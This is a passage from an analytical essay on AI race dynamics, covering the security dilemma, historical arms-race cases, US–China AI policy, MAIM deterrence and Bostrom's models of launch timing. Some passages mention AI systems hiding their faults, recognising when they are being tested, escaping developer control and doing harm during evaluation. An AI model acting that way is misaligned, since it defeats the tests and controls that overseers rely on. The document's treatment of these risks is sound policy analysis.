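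Amodei acknowledges that a leading company can pull the others up more strongly, but that being ahead also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is then running two races at once and encouraging others to join both. He thinks this is a bad bargain because he considers the practices at Anthropic's "top" woefully inadequate. He also points out that a company can set an example from second place, as Amodei himself says. If so, the race to the top is a reason to compete seriously, but a much weaker reason to release anything first.

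Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that good intentions can survive commercial incentives. He believes Amodei's concern is genuine but comes second to his ambitions, and notes that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". In his view, Amodei's proposals for regulation all happen to benefit Anthropic, and the company would revise them if they got in its way. The suspicion is reasonable, but a good rule can also suit a careful company. If Anthropic already runs the tests that a good law would require, the law will cost its competitors more.

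A rough calculation shows how much a race to the top has to achieve. Suppose three developers each have an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. Then a fourth developer joins, and its good example lowers every developer's risk, including its own. If each developer's risk falls to 7%, the total is 1 − 0.93⁴, or about 25%, which is slightly safer than before. If it falls only to 8%, the total rises to about 28%. The break-even point is 7.6%, so the example has to cut each developer's risk by about a quarter just to offset the risk of adding another developer. The cut has to be larger if the newcomer also makes the others hurry.

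## Why governments fear that a window is closing

AI companies and the American government often mention China when they explain why they cannot slow down alone. Scholars of international relations have studied this kind of fear since the early Cold War, mostly to explain wars. Their ideas also help explain why a government might rush to deploy something it does not understand.

### The security dilemma

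Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* starts from the fact that no authority stands above states, which makes it hard even for states content with the status quo to reach goals they share. In a security dilemma, what one state does to protect itself makes others less safe. If one country builds a shield against missiles, for example, its rival may worry that the country could now attack without fear of retaliation. The rival then builds more missiles, and both end up poorer and no safer, although neither wanted a war.

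The dilemma is milder when each side can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. This is difficult with AI because a model that finds flaws in a country's own software can find them in a rival's too. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AI capabilities are also harder to count than aircraft or missiles. Two governments can therefore look at the same evidence and disagree about who is ahead.

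### Better now than later

A state that expects to weaken relative to its rival has an extra reason to hurry. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera calls this a window: an opportunity that will pass, or a period of vulnerability that is about to begin. (It differs from a decisive window, which concerns influence over the long-run future.) His lecture notes, *Military Power and the Causes of War*, describe how a declining state reasons that "war is better now than later". Such a state also cuts negotiations short and puts little trust in promises from a rising rival that will soon be strong enough to break them.

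Suppose a state values peace at 0.5, victory at 1 and defeat at 0, and fighting lowers the value of either outcome by 0.3. The state has a 60% chance of winning today, so war now is worth 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3. In ten years its chance will be 30%, so a war then would be worth 0.3 − 0.3 = 0. If the state puts the probability of that later war at *w*, waiting is worth 0.5(1 − *w*), and attacking now is better when *w* is above 40%. If its chance of winning stayed at 60%, attacking now would never be better than waiting.

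The decision therefore depends on guesses about how far the state will fall behind and how likely its rival is to exploit that. Van Evera thinks leaders often guess badly. He writes that windows are "common in perception, rare in reality", and quotes the German chancellor Otto von Bismarck's description of preventive war as suicide from fear of death.

Richard Ned Lebow's article *Windows of opportunity* (1984) asks whether states attack when they have a temporary military advantage. Americans were then arguing about a "window of vulnerability" in which Soviet missiles could supposedly destroy most of the United States' land-based missiles. The Soviet Union did not attack. Any test of the idea has to count cases where states held back as well as wars. Germany did not attack Russia in 1905, when Russia had just lost a war to Japan and faced a revolution at home. Germany went to war in 1914,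 when Russia was much stronger and still growing. The United States did not use its nuclear monopoly to attack the Soviet Union in the late 1940s, although even Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed doing so.

States do sometimes go to war because they fear a window is closing. Van Evera's examples include Japan's attack on the United States in 1941 and the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. These few cases cannot establish how often a window leads to war, but they show that leaders can resist one. Governments can justify deploying an AI system early to themselves much more easily than starting a war, so they may resist it less often.

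### The race against a German bomb

Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in December 1938. In August 1939, Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that a very powerful bomb might be possible and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from Czech mines. Germany also had Werner Heisenberg, one of the world's best physicists, and after invading Norway in 1940 it controlled a plant that made heavy water, which is useful for building a reactor. Many of the scientists who later joined the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, had fled from the Nazis and feared that Hitler would get the bomb first.

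By early 1942 the German army had concluded that an atomic bomb would not be ready in time to affect the war, and it gave up control of most of the research. That June, Heisenberg discussed the work with the armaments minister, Albert Speer, who continued to support it on a modest scale. The Manhattan Project started in earnest a few months later. It employed around 130,000 people at its peak and cost about $2 billion, which by a common estimate was about a thousand times the German project's budget. In December 1942 a team in Chicago produced a self-sustaining chain reaction, which the Germans never achieved.

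For most of its existence, the Manhattan Project was racing against a German programme that was not close to building a bomb. Its leaders had little way of knowing this until late November 1944, when an American intelligence team found German physicists' papers in Strasbourg. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project around the end of that year, after learning that Germany had given up on a bomb, but almost all his colleagues stayed. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the United States tested its first bomb ten weeks later.

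Work on the bomb continued only partly because of momentum. The war with Japan was still going on, and some officials were already thinking about the Soviet Union. But Japan was nowhere near having a bomb, so the original reason for haste was gone, and such a large project had no procedure for reviewing whether haste was still necessary.

The early fear of a German bomb was mistaken but reasonable, because in 1941 nobody in Washington could rule one out, and underestimating Hitler could have been disastrous. A decision never to reassess that fear would have been harder to defend.

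### The missile gap

The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile in August 1957 and launched the first satellite, Sputnik, that October. In November a panel of experts reported to President Eisenhower that the United States might soon be dangerously vulnerable. American intelligence agencies estimated in August 1958 that the Soviet Union could have 100 such missiles in 1960 and 500 in 1961 or, at the latest, 1962. John F. Kennedy made the resulting "missile gap" a theme of his 1960 presidential campaign.

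In 1961 the Soviet Union had about four operational intercontinental missiles, and the United States already had dozens. That September, an estimate that used photographs from the first spy satellites put the Soviet total at 10 to 25 launchers, still too high but far below 500.

The 1958 figures described what Soviet factories could build if the government gave missiles priority, but many people read them as a forecast. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the mistake by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. Americans had made a similar error about bombers a few years earlier. A spy plane photographed many Soviet bombers at one base, and analysts assumed that other bases had as many, but the whole fleet was there. The United States responded to the supposed bomber gap by building a fleet that peaked at more than 2,500 bombers.

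The Kennedy administration learned in its first year that there was no missile gap in the Soviet Union's favour, but it still settled on a force of 1,000 new Minuteman missiles. It had other reasons for building them, including the chance that the Soviet Union would later build many more. By the early 1970s the Soviet Union had more intercontinental missiles than the United States, and the American build-up may have been one of the causes.

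Van Evera argues that Soviet leaders learned in late 1961 that the United States had nuclear superiority, feared it would use this to subjugate them, and therefore recklessly caused the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. If he is right, an imaginary Soviet lead had helped to produce a real American one, and the Soviet Union took the greater risk because it was behind.

### When the fear was justified

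Governments also underestimate their rivals. In July 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency estimated that the Soviet Union would most likely have its first nuclear bomb in mid-1953. The Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. In the 1930s, people in Britain correctly warned that Germany was rearming for war, though some of them exaggerated the number of German aircraft.

Stalin also had good reason to think the United States was building a bomb during the war, because his spies had told him so. Germany's fear of Russia in 1914 was accurate in a narrower sense. Russia was expanding its army and railways, and German generals expected to be at a disadvantage by about 1917. They were right about the trend, but acting on it was unwise, because the war they hoped to win destroyed the German Empire.

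These cases suggest asking what evidence a government has for its fears, though they give no simple rule for discounting those fears. Photographs or captured papers that show what a rival has done are much stronger evidence than an estimate of what it could do.

### What Washington and Beijing say they want

The Trump administration published *America's AI Action Plan* in July 2025. Its opening, quoted in Asia Times, describes the United States as "in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". The plan argues that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. In the preamble, quoted by Carvao (2025), Trump called the matter a "national security imperative". These statements concern a broad advantage in AI, which a country could pursue without trying to be the first to build superintelligence.

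Officials spoke more starkly in September 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that if China pulled away on AI, "then nothing else would matter", according to *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026). A few days later, Amodei asked the industry to slow down. Trump replied the next day that the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins", according to ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). He accepted that there could be guardrails but blamed "negative forces" for the warnings.

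The government has not always acted as if it believed this. Rendall and colleagues point out that it has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports, for example by letting Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government convinced that nothing else mattered would presumably have blocked those sales.

China's main statement of its AI aims is the *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan*, which its cabinet, the State Council, issued in July 2017. The plan calls for China to become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. It also calls for seizing a strategic opportunity and building a "first-mover advantage", so the idea of a window of opportunity is not only American. The State Council's *AI Plus* policy of August 2025 focuses more on adoption. It aims for new AI devices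 and agents to exceed 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Neither document sets the goal of reaching superintelligence before the United States.

Chinese spending is large but does not look like an all-out race. A state-backed AI investment fund started in early 2025 with about 60 billion yuan, or $8 billion. In February 2025 the technology company Alibaba promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on AI and cloud infrastructure over three years. Google's parent company, Alphabet, made about $90 billion of capital investments in 2025, around five times the annual average of Alibaba's promise. These figures leave out secret military projects, and Alibaba has since talked of spending more and of building superintelligence.

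In May 2024, China set up the third phase of its national chip fund with 344 billion yuan of public money, about as much as the first two phases combined. This looks like a security dilemma, because the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to protect its lead, which gave China a stronger reason to make its own.

Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not obviously talk or act, at least in public, as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge* (Volz and Metz, 2026) describes both countries as locked in a race that each considers decisive. Public documents fit the first account better, but they could miss a secret Chinese effort, as they missed the Soviet bomb programme.

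### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

A state that expects its rivals to sabotage any bid for dominance may decide not to make one. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They argue that rivals have a reason to stop a state from building superintelligence whether or not it can keep control of it. If it loses control, every other state is in danger, and if it keeps control, it can do what it likes to the others.

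Rival governments could start by spying on an AI project and secretly corrupting its training data, while holding overt cyberattacks and missile strikes in reserve. Burying the project's data centre deep underground would protect it from missiles, but construction would take three to five times as long, and spies and hackers could still get in.

Hendrycks and colleagues propose deterrence, along with keeping AI chips from terrorists and rogue states and making more chips at home. They also want rivals to agree in advance what would count as a provocation, and to build large data centres far from cities. They reject three alternatives. They argue that leaving AI unregulated would give terrorists dangerous capabilities. A voluntary moratorium would fail, in their view, because armies want the capabilities that would trigger it and nobody could check that the others had stopped. They also argue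 that a "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence would be visible to satellites and would provoke an attack.

They think deterrence would counter the temptation to accept a large risk of losing control in order to avoid defeat. They contrast this with Arthur Compton, a leader of the wartime bomb project. When scientists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, Compton reportedly set the acceptable risk at three in a million.

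Critics doubt that the threat would be credible. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless, especially while many leaders consider superintelligence science fiction. They think an attack becomes more likely once a rival's AI is plainly improving itself rapidly. But AI research has been speeding up gradually, so there may never be an obvious moment to act.

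Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that deterrence would slow AI progress but probably not stop it for good. They also warn that if developers learned to resist cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, and that would be dangerously unstable. Better defences could even open a window for attack, because a state that saw its rival burying a data centre would have a few years to attack it and a strong reason not to wait.

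Despite these problems, MAIM would, unlike a race, slow both sides down. It could allow time for negotiations, but there would be a constant risk that somebody misjudges a threat.

### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) criticise the case for racing while accepting two assumptions they think it needs. The first is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, which requires a sudden leap in capability and a way to defeat nuclear deterrence. The second is that governments understand this and care most about survival. They argue that if both are true, a state that races has to overcome three dangers.

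1. **War.** A rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has a reason to attack before the project is finished. If its spies can steal the technology, it may not need to attack, but then the leader loses its lead.
2. **Loss of control.** A system that can defeat every army is extremely dangerous if its makers lose control of it. As with any rapid self-improvement, they would also have little time for safeguards.
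3. **Concentration of power.** The few people who control the system could overpower their own country as well. Americans who race to protect democracy from China might lose it at home.

A race might avoid provoking war if the rival did not understand the stakes, if the leader could hide its project, or if the rival thought it could win. Katzke and Futerman reply that there is no reason to race a rival that doesn't understand the stakes, that a project this large is very hard to hide, and that a rival that expects to win must be close behind, which leaves the leader no spare time for safety.

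They give an example in which racing still looks rational. The United States believes it has a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. A government that considers human extinction and defeat by China equally bad would go ahead. (Compton, by contrast, thought it better to live under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity.) But the example leaves out the risk that building superintelligence provokes a ruinous war. If that risk is 15%, the chance of disaster from building rises to 1 − 0.85 × 0.9, or 23.5%. This is higher than the 20% risk from not building, so racing becomes the worse choice even for that government.

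Katzke and Futerman call the result a trust dilemma, another name for a stag hunt. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table swaps the 2 and the 0, which contradicts their text.) A state that thinks its rival will hold back with probability *q* expects 10*q* from holding back and 2*q* + (1 − *q*) from racing, so it should hold back if *q* is above one ninth. If mutual restraint were worth only 3, *q* would have to be above one half. Whether a little trust is enough therefore depends on how much better mutual restraint is than a race, and the two governments may disagree about that.

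Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, defends racing by arguing that a healthy lead gives a country time to spend on safety. Rendall and colleagues object that this assumes China would let the United States reach superintelligence, and that the American government would then choose to spend its lead on safety.

*The Manhattan Trap* is weaker on the case of a rival that does not understand what is at stake. The United States might race because it expects China to understand in three years and wants to finish before then. This would be a window in Van Evera's sense, and if the estimate were right, the risk of war would be lower than the argument implies. The other two dangers would remain. The argument is also weak against someone who expects AI to strengthen countries gradually. Katzke and Futerman accept this, and they do not object to seeking a general technological advantage.

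### What makes a government feel pressed

Across these cases, a government feels pressed to move early if it believes a lead would be decisive, knows little about its rival, distrusts that rival, and cannot check what the rival is doing.

| Condition | German bomb, 1942 | Missile gap, 1960 | AI, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in a decisive lead | One bomb might decide the war | A surprise attack might destroy American bombers on the ground | American leaders say that whoever wins AI wins |
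| Poor knowledge of the rival | Almost no information from inside the programme | Spy planes had covered only part of the country | Anyone can test public models, but not internal ones |
| Distrust | The countries were at war | Cold War | Deep mutual suspicion, according to Volz and Metz |
| No means of checking | None | None until satellites | No agreed inspections |

The missile gap shows that removing one condition can change a great deal. Satellites ended the American argument about how many missiles Khrushchev had, though they did not make Americans trust him. Measurements of the gap between American and Chinese AI models play a similar role, but only for systems already on the market. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The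 channel could keep an accident from being mistaken for an attack, but neither government would learn from it what the other is training.

The conditions can also put pressure on both sides at once. American leaders may fear that China will catch up, while Chinese leaders, who have far fewer advanced chips, may fear that AI-driven research will soon give the United States a lead China cannot close. Rendall and colleagues worry particularly about Taiwan, which China claims and which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

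### Whether talk of a race creates one

Rendall and colleagues think China may feel compelled to race if the American story of an AI race takes hold. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who considers this story "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", many of them in an industry that benefits from it. Even if some of these people believe what they say, the effect on Beijing could be the same.

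Public statements can change a rival's estimate of what defeat would mean. Amodei wrote in 2024 that democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and perhaps an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. A Chinese official who took this seriously would have to consider what would happen to China in such a world. Statements like this raise a rival's estimate of *w*, the likelihood that a stronger country will use its strength.

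But American talk cannot be the only cause. China set up its first national chip fund in 2014 and published its AI plan in 2017, years before anyone in Washington proposed a Manhattan Project for AGI. Chinese companies also have commercial reasons to build better models. Showing that talk matters would require evidence that Chinese plans or spending changed in response to it. The clearest candidate is China's later chip funding, which seems to be a response to export controls more than to speeches.

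Governments and companies would not solve the problem by saying less. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing research on fission. He concluded that the Americans were secretly working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme. American AI companies now withhold their strongest models and publish less about how they build them. An analyst in Beijing could likewise take this as a sign of a secret programme.

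## How long it is worth waiting

Fear of a rival is a reason to hurry, but how much it should count depends on what an AI developer would gain by waiting. Economists have studied this kind of gain since the 1970s, at first using examples about wilderness.

### What the chance to learn is worth

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered land whose value as wilderness is uncertain and which cannot be restored once it is built on. An owner who preserves the land can still build later, after learning more, but an owner who builds cannot change course. Preserving the land is therefore worth more than today's best estimate of its value suggests. Claude Henry made a similar argument the same year. Economists call the extra value of preserving the land option value, or quasi-option value to distinguish it from a related idea about dislike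 of risk. According to the OECD's account of cost-benefit analysis, it arises only when uncertainty and an irreversible step coincide with an opportunity to learn.

Suppose a developer has a system with a 20% chance of doing irreversible harm of 100 if released. If the system is safe, releasing it brings a gain of 30 now or 25 one period later. The developer will know whether it is safe by the later date.

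- Releasing now is worth 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 100 = 4.
- Waiting is worth 0.8 × 25 = 20, because the developer will not release a harmful system.

Releasing now has a positive expected value, so it would pass a simple cost-benefit test, but waiting is worth five times as much. All of that advantage comes from what the developer learns while waiting. If it learned nothing, releasing a period later would be worth 0.8 × 25 − 20 = 0, and the developer should release now.

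Waiting can be worthwhile even if testing misses some harmful systems. If a period of testing catches a share *d* of harmful systems and never rejects a safe one, waiting is worth 20*d*, which is better than releasing now if *d* is more than a fifth.

Suppose a rival is building a system that shares any flaw in the developer's own, and that the rival releases first with probability *r* if the developer waits. When the rival releases first, the developer gets only 10 if the systems are safe and −100 if they are not, an average of −12. Waiting is therefore worth 20(1 − *r*) − 12*r* = 20 − 32*r*, so it remains the better choice as long as *r* is below one half. If the tests catch only half of all harmful systems, that limit falls to about 27%.

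### Bostrom's comparison with surgery

The example leaves out a harm of waiting that has nothing to do with rivals, the deaths that occur in the meantime. Bostrom (2026) focuses on these deaths in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing. He therefore compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and rejects the more common comparison with Russian roulette.

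His paper takes a person-affecting standpoint, which here means counting only the interests of people already alive. An impersonal standpoint would also count people who might exist in the future. He treats deployment as a single event, the launch, though he accepts that the real process may be gradual.

In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence. After a successful launch, everyone's death rate falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. After a failed launch, everyone dies immediately. If *x* is the probability of failure, launching now increases life expectancy if

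(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds when *x* is below about 97%.

This threshold compares launching now with never launching, so it can't be used to argue against waiting five years. It also depends on a huge gain in lifespan, and would be 33% if a successful launch added only 20 years.

A LessWrong commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* pointed out that the same arithmetic applies to a launch certain to kill 97% of people and give the other 3% very long lives. Almost everyone would find such a launch monstrous. Bostrom replied that it would be highly misleading to say his calculation makes a 97% risk "acceptable", because the calculation leaves out fairness, people's dislike of risk and other considerations.

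The model also assumes that nothing is worse than death, but a failed launch might lock people into life under a cruel regime. If failure meant 1,400 years of life, each as bad as a year after a successful launch would be good, the condition would become (1 − 2*x*) × 1,400 > 40, and the threshold would fall to 49%.

### The point at which waiting stops paying

Bostrom next lets safety research reduce the risk while people wait. Some of the best waiting times in his basic model are:

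| Yearly fall in risk | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

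It is worth waiting longest when the initial risk is high and research progresses fairly slowly. People gain too little by waiting if research makes little progress, and they don't have to wait long if progress is rapid.

These assumptions also imply a level of risk at which people should stop waiting. Bostrom does not give that level for the basic model, so the following is a fresh calculation from his assumptions. Let *p* be the current risk and *m*₀ = 1/40 and *m*₁ = 1/1,400 the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the risk falls by 10% a year, its continuous rate of decline is *r* = −ln 0.9, or about 0.105. Each year of waiting then has two effects on life expectancy:

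- It adds the year itself, plus *pr*/*m*₁ years because the launch is safer.
- It takes away *m*₀(1 − *p*)/*m*₁ years, because some people die before they can benefit.

The gain equals the loss when

*p* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*) = 0.0243/0.1304,

or about 19%. At a risk of 50%, a year of waiting adds about 75 years of life expectancy and costs 17.5. At 19%, both figures are about 28. It takes 9.4 years for the risk to fall from 50% to 19%, which agrees with the table.

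Under these assumptions, the best policy is to launch a system that has almost a one in five chance of killing everyone. This result depends heavily on *m*₀, which reflects how soon people would otherwise die. By the same formula, someone with a 6% chance of dying this year, roughly the risk at 80, should accept a launch at a risk of 36%. A young adult with a 0.1% chance should wait until the risk is below 0.3%, or until age has made waiting more dangerous. Bostrom discusses this conflict between old and young, and argues that giving priority to the worst-off favours an earlier launch, since people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait.

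Medical progress without AGI would also change how long it is worth waiting. If it cut death rates by 90%, the threshold would fall to about 1.7%, and reaching it from 50% would take 32 years. Bostrom acknowledges that this could justify a much longer wait, but he does not estimate how likely such a breakthrough is. Several commenters considered this a serious gap, and they are right, because AI is already speeding up some drug research.

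### How much the answer depends on the assumptions

Bostrom adds considerations one at a time and concludes that the basic result still holds. That conclusion is fair for a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year. The best wait rises from 9.4 years to 11.3 if people value each later year 3% less than the one before. It then drops to 6.7 if life after a successful launch is also twice as good, and rises to 8.4 if people are also somewhat averse to gambling with their lives.

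The result is much less stable when safety research is slow. If the same 50% risk falls by only 1% a year, these four versions of the model give waits of zero, 29, zero and 4.4 years. Nobody knows how quickly research will reduce the risk, or even what the risk is today, so the exact waiting times are not very reliable. Bostrom advises readers not to focus on them.

One commenter worried that people who consulted the model every year would always be advised to wait a few more years. This would not happen in the basic model, because the advice depends on the current level of risk, which would have fallen since they last checked. Real institutions might still procrastinate. Bostrom notes that the people in charge may usually be healthy enough to prefer waiting, so that each new group of leaders finds its own reasons for delay.

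### Pausing once the system exists

Bostrom's practical advice comes from a more detailed model with two phases. Phase 1 lasts until AGI is technically ready, and Phase 2 is a deliberate pause before launch. He expects a "safety windfall" at the start of Phase 2, when researchers can study the real system and use its abilities to help them. Progress then slows because they have already solved the easier problems.

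In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away and the risk falls by 5% a year until then. Once the system exists, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for about four months, 25% for the next year, 5% for the five years after that, and then 2%. If the risk today is 50%, the best pause is 1.3 years. Multiplying out these rates gives a risk of 39% when the system is ready, 27% after the first four months and 20% at launch. The first four months of the pause reduce the risk by a larger proportion than the five years before AGI.

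If people in this scenario could also choose how long Phase 1 lasts, they would skip it and still pause for 1.3 years. They would launch 3.7 years before AGI would otherwise have been ready, at a risk of 26%. Bostrom summarises the lesson as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning moving quickly to AGI and then being ready to slow down before deploying it fully.

The windfall is plausible, and Amodei gives a similar reason for thinking that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little. But the rates in the scenario are illustrative, and the advice depends largely on them. Access to the system will help researchers less if they can learn most of what they need from weaker systems, or if the system is good at hiding its faults.

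The advice also requires people to stop at the right time. Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, observes in his newsletter *Import AI 445* that critics might compare this to catching a falling knife. Research may speed up so gradually that nobody can agree when Phase 2 has begun. A system can also do harm before its launch, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 while the company was still evaluating them. And the pause would come when rivals have the most to gain by moving. Bostrom likes the idea of a leading developer using its lead for extra precautions, but a pause of 1.3 years is longer than most leads.

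### Letting tests decide

Waiting is most useful when test results can change the decision. In another version of the model, Bostrom assumes nobody knows the system's initial risk, which is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. Each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth, researchers run a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk.

In a simplified calculation using Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating probabilities, the seven possible risks start with an average of 50%. Passing one such test lowers the average to about 20%, and failing it raises the average to about 80%. A second pass lowers the figure only to about 12%, not counting any safety work done between the tests. Such tests are good at identifying terrible systems but poor at telling a 10% risk from a 20% risk.

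The best plan is then to launch if the tests go well and keep working on the system if they do not, instead of fixing a launch date. Bostrom points out that this plan is worth little unless the people in charge are willing to act on the results. A dangerous system must also fail the tests more often than a safe one, which may not happen if the system can tell when it is being tested.

### Counting people who do not exist yet

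In 2003, Bostrom took the impersonal standpoint and reached a very different conclusion. He argued that even a very long delay can be worthwhile if it reduces the risk of extinction, because the future could contain vastly more people than are alive today.

If the future could last for hundreds of millions of years, losing a few decades of it hardly matters. The main cost of waiting is that something else, such as an engineered pandemic, might destroy civilisation first. If the yearly chance of this is *h*, and a successful launch would remove it, the stopping rule is to launch when *p* = *h*/(*h* + *r*). With *h* at 0.1% and the risk from AI falling by 10% a year, the best time to launch is when that risk reaches about 0.9%. Starting from a risk of 50%, this takes 38 years, compared with just over nine from the person-affecting standpoint.

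Slow safety research raises the acceptable risk here too. If the risk falls by only 2% a year, the threshold is about 5%, though reaching it from 50% would take more than a century. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) is surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also warns that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept larger risks than humanity should. Because of risk compensation, spreading safety techniques among them may not always make the world safer.

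*The standard case for delaying AI appears to rest on non-utilitarian assumptions* challenges the impersonal case for delay. It argues that an AI catastrophe differs from an asteroid strike because AI systems could build a civilisation of their own, a point MacAskill also makes. Anyone who wants to wait for the sake of the far future therefore needs a reason to think that an AI civilisation would be worse than ours. That is a judgement about values and cannot be derived from a timing model, though many people would consider it obvious.

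### What living people would choose

Even people who care mostly about those already alive may reject Bostrom's analysis, because living people want their children to grow up and humanity to continue, as well as long and pleasant lives for themselves. Bostrom considers people's concern for their relatives but thinks it roughly cancels out, because grandparents might prefer a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, while the young might prefer an earlier one for their parents'. This argument leaves out any wish for humanity to survive.

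A small willingness to sacrifice for future generations greatly delays the launch in the basic model. A commenter reran the model assuming that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for this purpose. With an initial risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the launch moved from 8 months away to 11 years away. The risk at launch fell from 19% to about 6%, and people could still expect about 1,000 years of life.

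In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. He thinks a developer should have the agreement of at least a solid majority of the world's population before building superintelligence. In his view, an ordinary person would think it mad to be asked whether they would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for a 1,000-year life. He may be wrong, since people accept dangerous operations when they are ill enough. But patients choose surgery for themselves, while launching superintelligence would impose the risk on everyone, including people who feel well.

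Häggström also accuses Bostrom of a "motte-and-bailey" tactic, promoting a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when criticized. Bostrom's paper states that its analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, and he told critics that he would not defend the person-affecting standpoint as the whole truth, since he considers it one part of a more complicated view. Examining one part of a view separately is normal in philosophy, but the paper also presents moving quickly to AGI as a possible practical implication, and its models support that advice only for people who largely share its standpoint.

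### Economists on gradual adoption

Economists have asked similar questions about AI that raises incomes. In a 2024 paper that Bostrom summarises, Charles Jones considers a planner who can run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. How long the planner should run it depends heavily on how quickly extra income stops making people better off.

Suppose the AI makes incomes grow by 10% a year and has a 1% yearly chance of killing everyone. A year of life at today's income is worth 6 units, and multiplying income by *c* adds ln *c* units. If the planner stops using the AI after *T* years, the payoff is (6 + 0.1*T*)e^(−0.01*T*), which is highest at 40 years. By then incomes are 55 times as high, and the total risk of extinction has reached 33%. Now suppose instead that multiplying income by *c* adds only 1 − 1/*c* units, so extra income can never add more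 than 1 unit. The planner should then stop after about four and a half years, at a total risk of 4%. Jones also finds that the planner should tolerate much more risk if the AI lowers death rates, because extra years of life lose value more slowly than extra money does.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study how a technology should be adopted across many sectors while society learns about its risks. They find that the best path is gradual and convex, slow at first and then faster. The reasoning is similar to option value, except that society can adopt the technology partially rather than all or nothing.

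*Regulating Transformative Technologies* also finds, paradoxically, that faster growth is a reason to adopt more slowly if the potential damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity. For example, suppose a technology is worth 10 this year. Next year it will be worth 10*g* if it proves harmless, which has an 80% chance, and −50*g* if it proves harmful, where *g* is the factor by which its productivity grows. Adoption cannot be reversed. Adopting now is worth 10 − 2*g*, while waiting a year to find out is worth 8*g*. Without growth, *g* is 1 and both choices are worth 8. If productivity doubles, adopting now is worth 6 and waiting is worth 16. Rapid growth makes the first year's benefits small compared with the later gains and losses that depend on the decision.

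In this model, companies left to themselves adopt AI too quickly if they do not pay for all the damage they cause. Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* reports the economists' tentative view that slower deployment is probably better, perhaps through a tax on machine learning combined with restrictions in particular sectors. The model mostly concerns misuse of systems that people can keep out of a hospital or a bank. It applies much less to a system that might escape its developer's control, since a rule for hospitals would not contain such a system.

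A rule meant to delay dangerous uses of AI may also discourage people from developing safe ones. Gans (2024), who studies the best rate of AI adoption when harms are uncertain, cites evidence of a similar effect on implants, where patenting fell by 35% after a potential extension of product liability.

### Whether use teaches what waiting cannot

Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed "independent learning," meaning that information arrives with time whether or not anyone builds on the land. This assumption is doubtful for AI because developers learn some things only when many people use a system. In those cases, they may gain more from a limited release than from waiting.

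Return to the system with a 20% chance of doing harm of 100. Suppose that waiting teaches the developer nothing, but releasing the system to 5% of users for one period reveals whether it is harmful. If this trial does a share *h* of the full harm, a gradual release is worth

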